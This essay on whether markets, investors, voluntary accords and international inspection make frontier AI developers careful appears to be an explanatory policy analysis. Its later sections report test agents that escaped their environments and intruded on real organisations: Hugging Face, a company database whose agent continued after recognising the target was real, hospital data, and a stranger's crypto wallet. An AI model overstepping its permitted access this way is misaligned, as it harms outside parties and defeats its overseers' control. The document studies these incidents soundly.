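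This is bad news for frontier AI, because the provider in Tsoy's model corresponds to the developer. A minimum safety standard for the provider would help, because in the model it never lowers total safety, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice. Tsoy's model also omits people outside the market. A travel agency can lose customers over a rude chatbot, but it is unlikely to lose any because a stranger used the same language model to attack a power station. Tsoy's model therefore supports the view that markets discipline companies for faults that customers experience themselves, but few of those faults threaten national security.

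### What shareholders stand to lose

Investors may do more to make the leading developers careful, because these companies have become so valuable. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion.

In the earlier example, the $200 million safeguard was worth buying for a company that expected to bear more than $20 billion of a $50 billion loss. For a company worth $2 trillion, losing $20 billion means a 1 percent fall in the share price. If such a disaster would make the shares fall by slightly more than that, the company has enough reason to buy the safeguard even if no court would order it to pay damages. This may be the best argument that developers already have good reason to be careful.

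But the same high valuation makes delay expensive. The safeguard removes a 1 percent chance that shareholders lose $20 billion, so it is worth $200 million to them, or 0.01 percent of the company's value. If the safeguard is a delay that lets a rival take even 0.02 percent of that value, shareholders are better off without it. Investors also can't punish the company for a disaster they don't connect to it, so harms that nobody can trace have little effect on the share price.

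### Promises and outside evaluators

Developers also share a reputation, which gives each of them a reason to behave well and to want its rivals to do the same. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt it even if its own models were not to blame, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). A joint promise to be careful could therefore serve everyone's interests.

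Six companies made one on 29 September 2026, when leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

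1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
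4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Trump called it morally binding. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Even if Gan is right that the Accord won't slow the race, the third layer could make a difference, because an evaluator can see what happens inside a developer, which customers and investors can't.

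How much difference evaluators make depends on what they may see and publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, comparing them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

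A developer could lose customers after a damning report from one of these evaluators, which gives it a reason to fix problems first. But the companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms of access, so a developer with more to hide could offer less. Banks, by contrast, have to let government examiners in.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes rewarding developers that join a voluntary oversight scheme. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would remove one of the few ways developers can be made to bear victims' losses, so the scheme would make companies more careful only if the certifiers required more care than the threat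 of lawsuits would have produced.

### How the companies have behaved

Outsiders learn about developers' conduct mostly from leaks and the companies' own disclosures, so the evidence is patchy. The most damaging piece, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives because they feared the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further protections. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal complaints about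 security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

According to a Chinese summary of the Times report (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for employees to raise concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research. OpenAI also held back the release of its GPT-6.1 model.

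The emails make it hard to blame ignorance alone, because someone had warned the executives. They may still have thought the employees were wrong, and the published accounts don't establish what better monitoring would have cost or whether it would have prevented the attacks. But the executives' answer does expose a weakness in the argument that customer demand makes companies careful. Customers want new models on time as well as safe ones, and they can see a late release much more easily than a gap in monitoring.

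OpenAI's response partly supports the case for markets. Slowing research and withholding a model are expensive, so the company bore part of the cost of its failure. But it changed course only after its models had attacked other organisations. A company that expected to bear most of the loss from such attacks would have had good reason to act on the first warning.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, Ortutay reports, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by its rival SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also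 warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

The length of these warnings is weak evidence of care, because American companies have to tell prospective investors about such risks, and a clear warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue later. Their content is more informative. When Anthropic explains why inadequate safety measures would matter, it lists incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, all of which could hurt its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little to say about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The objection is fair, although a prospectus by design covers only the losses that fall on shareholders.

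Anthropic would answer that it doesn't exist only for its shareholders. Its founders write in a letter to investors that they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", and they present the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

OpenAI has put off its own public share sale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay need not leave it short of money. If Altman gave the real reason, it counts against the idea that investors make companies careful, because it suggests that public shareholders would make safe decisions harder.

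Voluntary commitments also last only as long as a company wants to keep them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that in November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited that decision among their reasons. A company can make a reasonable case for dropping such a promise if rivals won't pause too, but anyone who relies on reputation to make developers keep their promises has to explain why it didn't do so here.

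Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

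A company that holds back a model customers would pay for gives up revenue, which would be surprising if companies counted only their own immediate profits. Anthropic's withholding of Mythos is a similar case. But a company gives up less if it keeps using the model itself.

### Figures that would settle the question

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much of the expected harm the companies bear. The closest thing to a public spending figure comes from CNAS, which cites reports that safeguards use 5 to 16 percent of the computing power that leading models need to answer requests. That is a lot for something the law mostly doesn't require. But some filters protect the developer's sales, such as those that stop a chatbot from insulting customers, while others mainly protect strangers, such as those that stop it from helping with a cyberattack. A useful account of safety and security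 spending would separate the two, and would cover testing, research and protection against theft as well as filters.

The reactions of customers and investors would be even more informative. Suppose an incident costs outsiders $1 billion and causes a developer worth $1.4 trillion to lose 0.1 percent of its value. Its shareholders have lost $1.4 billion, more than the victims did, so the company has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. If its value doesn't fall and no customers leave, the company has borne almost none of the loss. Researchers could make this comparison for every known incident if developers disclosed cancelled contracts and the cost of delayed releases. One case would not be enough, because share prices move for many reasons and private companies don't have a daily share price.

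Researchers would also need complete records of incidents, including those involving models that companies never released. CNAS proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, issue guidance on when companies must tell investors about the risks of misuse and misalignment. It also suggests that the government consider making developers report the most serious cases confidentially to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models.

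Without such records, even simple comparisons can mislead. OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does, and according to 杨's summary, OpenAI's models account for the largest number of worrying incidents. This could be because business customers make developers more careful, or because OpenAI looked harder for incidents or reported more of what it found.

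## The case that losing the lead would cost more

A company that builds the world's best AI model gives its country a benefit it can't fully charge for. The country's armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the model before their rivals have anything as good, and its diplomats can offer other governments access or refuse it. People who put the most weight on this benefit see safety rules as a threat to it.

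### The lead as a public good

The Trump administration set out this view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for removing rules that slow AI down and building data centres faster. Developers have made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning to the government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

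President Trump made this argument in May 2026 after cancelling the signing of an order that set up government vetting of advanced models. He was due to sign it on 21 May but disliked the text. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports him saying that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". He objected even though the vetting was supposed to be a voluntary collaboration with the companies. Less than two weeks later he signed a version that gives the government at most 30 days to examine a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

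A national lead is both a positive externality and a public good, so a safeguard that reduces it has a cost the developer does not bear. The earlier example of a $200 million safeguard that saves society $500 million left out any effect on the lead. Suppose the safeguard is a delay that shortens the country's lead by one month, and that a month is worth $400 million to national security. The total cost is then $600 million, which exceeds the $500 million saved, so the country does better without the safeguard. Under full liability, a developer that had to pay for every loss it caused would be too careful and adopt the safeguard anyway, because it would compare the $500 million in avoided losses only with its own cost of $200 million.

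Nobody has a reliable figure for what a month of lead is worth. The argument must also show that companies would go too slowly if the government left them alone, which is doubtful. A developer that beats a domestic rival by a month may win large contracts, but its country's position against China hardly changes. Competition at home can therefore push companies, like the labs in Gan's model, to go faster than even the national interest requires.

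### Why speed might not buy security

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules to win the race. The policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and racing ahead without those rules makes the country safer overall. The article rejects all three assumptions.

As evidence that leads don't last, it cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Its case that rules needn't slow anyone down is weaker. It argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and it credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But car makers had years to adapt to those standards, and the ones that adapted well could sell the result, whereas a compulsory one-month wait before a release lasts a month however well the developer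 handles it.

The argument that speed adds to the danger is more persuasive. If an American company releases a model without safeguards, foreign attackers can use it too, so a country that drops safeguards to stay ahead also arms some of its adversaries. The article predicts that the harm will come first from cyberattacks and disinformation, then from biological weapons, and eventually from systems that nobody can control.

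The article criticizes the extreme view that an extra month of speed is always worth more than any reduction in risk. Even the Trump administration doesn't seem to hold that view consistently, since Trump did eventually sign an order. A more moderate supporter of the lead could argue that being ahead gives a country time to be cautious. A country that is six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still be first. That is a good reason to want a lead, but only if the country is willing to give up part of it.

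### How far behind the rivals are

Everyone in this dispute needs to know how long the lead is. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. These comparisons also give a rough idea of China's position, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score of 337 matched what Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model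 came out. Any single figure therefore depends partly on the date of measurement.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. It found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its separate cybersecurity index showed a longer gap in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the score of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with those of earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, some needing only general technical experience and others deep expertise.

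| Measurement | Model | Ability | Time behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

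Public tests probably make the followers look closer to the lead than they are, because a developer can tune its model to questions that everyone has seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. The model reportedly fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test CAISI wrote itself.

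American developers also have stronger models they haven't released, so their lead inside the laboratory is probably longer than any of these figures. Chinese developers may be holding models back too, though less is known about them.

Forecasts of how far China trails have been unreliable. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the overall gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos, the first model with that ability, only five months earlier.

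The American lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A country with more computing power can run more copies of a model and try more experiments, so the United States would have an advantage even if Chinese models were equally good. Still, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh of the American computing power, possibly helped in part by copying American models.

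### What a few months can buy

Whether slowing down shrinks a country's lead depends on how its rivals make progress. Suppose an American company could release a dangerous model in January, and a Chinese company is on course to match it in July. The American company spends two more months on testing and releases its model in March. If the Chinese company works independently, it still matches the model in July, and the lead has shrunk from six months to four. But if it depends on learning from the American model, it doesn't match it until September. The lead is still six months, and everyone has gained two months to prepare.

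The same reasoning applies to speeding up. If the American company skips two months of planned testing and releases in November, its lead over an independent rival grows to eight months. But a rival that learns from the leader arrives in May, so the lead stays at six months and the danger comes sooner.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. In Raschka's data, several leading open-weight models released since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind the frontier when they came out, even though the frontier advanced a long way over that period. We would expect this if the followers were learning from the leaders, but it could also happen if both sped up equally.

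Either way, restraint by one country gains little time. If the American company in the example had cancelled its model, the world would have had six more months without such a model, or somewhat longer if the Chinese company needed the American one to learn from. A sprint also gains little, because a rival soon has the same capability and the country has already given up its safeguards. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave defenders a head start of about five months. That is useful if they use the time to repair software, but it does not replace a lasting limit.

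Supporters of the lead reasonably reply that a few months can bring a lot of progress. Epoch AI compares its four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI makes AI research four times as fast, a three-month lead would represent a year of progress at today's pace and could be decisive. But the same acceleration would leave developers less time to notice that a model was dangerous, so it also strengthens the case for caution.

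A lead also helps more against some threats than others. Having the better model matters in a conflict between states, but a criminal attacking a hospital only needs one that is good enough. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap in hacking ability has broadly held since July, when AISI estimated it at four to seven months. But freely available models have become much more capable since then. In AISI's latest tests on three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June. Although America kept its lead over those months, its hospitals became easier to attack unless their defences also improved.

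### A limit on how capable models may be

The way out of this dilemma is for everyone to slow down together. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they grant that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems, so the limits would be temporary. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September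 "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln(p)

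perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives this loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments.

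A cap on perplexity has an advantage over the more familiar idea of a cap on computing power, because it would catch progress that comes from using computing power more efficiently. Much recent progress is of this kind, as a METR employee points out in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A limit on loss would still miss a lot. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o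 and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If companies had to stop improving pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Kaplan also warns that the measure is easy to game. A company could, for instance, appear to stay within the limit by testing its model on unusually unpredictable text. Each company currently uses its own code, so nobody can compare the results.

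To verify such a limit, an outside body would need to test every company's models on a secret collection of text. It would have to measure loss per character, because different models divide text into fragments of different sizes. Inspectors would need access to each model straight after pretraining, and would have to test the finished version too, to catch gains from reinforcement learning. They would also need a way to know that the company wasn't training another model elsewhere. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan does discuss outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies.

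The agreement would also have to include Moonshot and Zhipu. A limit that bound only American companies would have the same weakness as one lab's restraint in Gan's model. Given the measured gaps, Chinese companies could reach the limit within months and then exceed it.

### Inspectors and international agencies

Rival governments could let each other's inspectors into their AI companies. A 1987 arms control treaty set a precedent by letting the United States and the Soviet Union each keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. But AI models are harder to count than missiles because anyone with access can copy them in secret.

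A Chinese inspector at OpenAI would have to find out what the company's newest model could do without learning how to build it. Both governments would need to trust the testing equipment, which should reveal only the agreed results. They would also need a complete list of large data centres and the right to visit them at short notice. The leading country has more secrets to lose, so inspections could reduce the lead it was trying to protect.

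Inspecting the hardware would reveal less. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that rely mainly on controlling computing power:

1. National regulators would require companies to report their largest training runs in advance, and might later require approval. The usual threshold when Belfield wrote was 10^26 calculations.
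2. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in a secure joint project.

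Verification would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique ID, backed by random audits. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't return the solution in time might be part of a secret training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Inspectors could later visit the data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

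Belfield argues that this would be easier than controlling nuclear technology in one respect. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies in the world, while every item on the main list of dual-use nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because by 2030 a single run might need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

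The plan depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that it would make much less sense if algorithms improved a lot or if companies could spread training over many sites. China's ability to stay close to the frontier with a tenth of the world's new computing power suggests that this is a serious problem. Chips that China makes for itself could also be left out of the registry unless China joined.

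China has something to gain from joining because it is short of advanced chips, but it might refuse an agreement that seemed designed to keep it in second place. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage of the joint project, so America and its allies would negotiate from a position of strength. Someone who cares mainly about the lead could support that. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and America's lead in models is only a few months.

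## Costs to critical infrastructure

The best-documented costs that frontier AI has imposed on outsiders so far are repair work, investigations and precautions, rather than blackouts or closed hospitals. These costs are much smaller than the catastrophes in models of AI races, but many of the people who bore them had no say in what any developer did, and several found out only months later.

### Ten thousand flaws

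Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic said that in a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

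Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the project's partners, whose software supports much of the internet and other essential infrastructure, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Outsiders can't check the partners' total yet, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of how reliable such counts are.

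| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired by 22 May | 75 |

More than a third of the reported flaws that people checked were less serious than Mythos had estimated or were not flaws. If the unchecked reports are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The true number would be lower if the checkers started with the most alarming cases.

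### From a flaw to an attack

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two abilities separately. The evidence on exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

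The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

One of the hardest tests for Mythos was curl, a heavily audited code library already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it saves people work by raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter.

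AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tests whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Seizing the network takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos took it over completely in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A second simulation focused on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks. Mythos at first failed this simulation, but Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

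Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A small water company's network may be more like the simulated ones than a large bank's is.

In other ways, the tests may understate the danger. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. AISI compares models over time using a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. A government attacking another country's power grid could use more tokens than either limit allows.

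Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. That is a fair point about the models' relative ability, but GPT-5.5's uneventful launch still suggests that high test scores don't quickly lead to large losses.

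### Who does the repairs

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. The restriction kept the model away from attackers but did not reduce the number of flaws that needed repairing.

Anthropic ran the open-source scan and checked the results with six security firms, but the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, had to write the repairs. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

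The figure of 75 repairs out of 530 makes the backlog look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many were still early in that period. Anthropic also probably missed some repairs that nobody announced. Still, businesses using a less powerful Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses being able to assign their own staff to repairs.

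Installing a software patch probably takes more work in total than writing it, because everyone who uses the software has to install it. If a volunteer spends 20 hours writing a patch and 50,000 organisations each spend one hour testing and installing it, the users together do 2,500 times as much work as the volunteer. Hospitals and power companies may need more than an hour, because they can't always switch off a machine to update it.

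AI accounts for only part of these costs. Companies that sold faulty software had put their customers at risk long before Mythos existed. The model makes repairs more urgent, because work that could have waited for a scheduled update now has to be finished before attackers get the same ability. Anthropic's caution gave operators a head start of about five months, which is little help if their supplier takes six months to provide a fix. Operators who finish in time end up safer than before.

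### Help with biology

A biological attack could do more harm than most cyberattacks, but the evidence that AI makes such an attack easier is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks that represented steps in producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that it was about 1.4 times as successful, with a plausible range from modestly less successful to 2.6 times as successful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based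 problems, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the studies suggest that AI helped novices more with knowledge than with laboratory skill. Both tested models much weaker than today's, so they can't show how much AI could help a novice now.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 some models also harmed outsiders without an attacker directing them. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer), and some of these agents got into other organisations' systems.

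The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or software on its site. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

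Other developers' safeguards made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A safeguard that protects people from misuse can therefore also hinder a victim's response to an attack, and that harm should be weighed in deciding whether the safeguard is worth having.

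Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, which made up three separate incidents, a model gained access to a real organisation's systems:

- In one incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. It kept going even after recognising that the company was real.
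- In another, a model put harmful software online for about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used.
- In the third, a model got into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up made this untrue. The failure occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even a failure this rare can harm several organisations when a developer runs so many tests. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the tests asked the models to attack something and left out the safeguards that customers' versions have.

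OpenAI's incidents affected more organisations. It had published 19 cases by 16 October (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026) and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

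Many of those affected had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which its moderators had to delete. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The most politically damaging case, a breach of an Australian Medicare portal, affected relations between governments more than anyone's medical care. None of these accounts describes an interruption to power, water or treatment, but they show that a test in one company's laboratory can reach a hospital data system unrelated to that company.

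### Months before anyone knew

Most of the organisations affected did not learn about the activity while it was happening.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected it itself; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic found them on 23–24 July and sent notices on 27 July |
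| German wiki | From mid-May | Outside researchers published it in early September |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September and published it in October |

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Late detection makes the harm worse, because a stolen credential works until somebody replaces it, and a victim that does not know about the theft has little reason to do so. A victim also cannot ask for compensation for an intrusion it never discovered.

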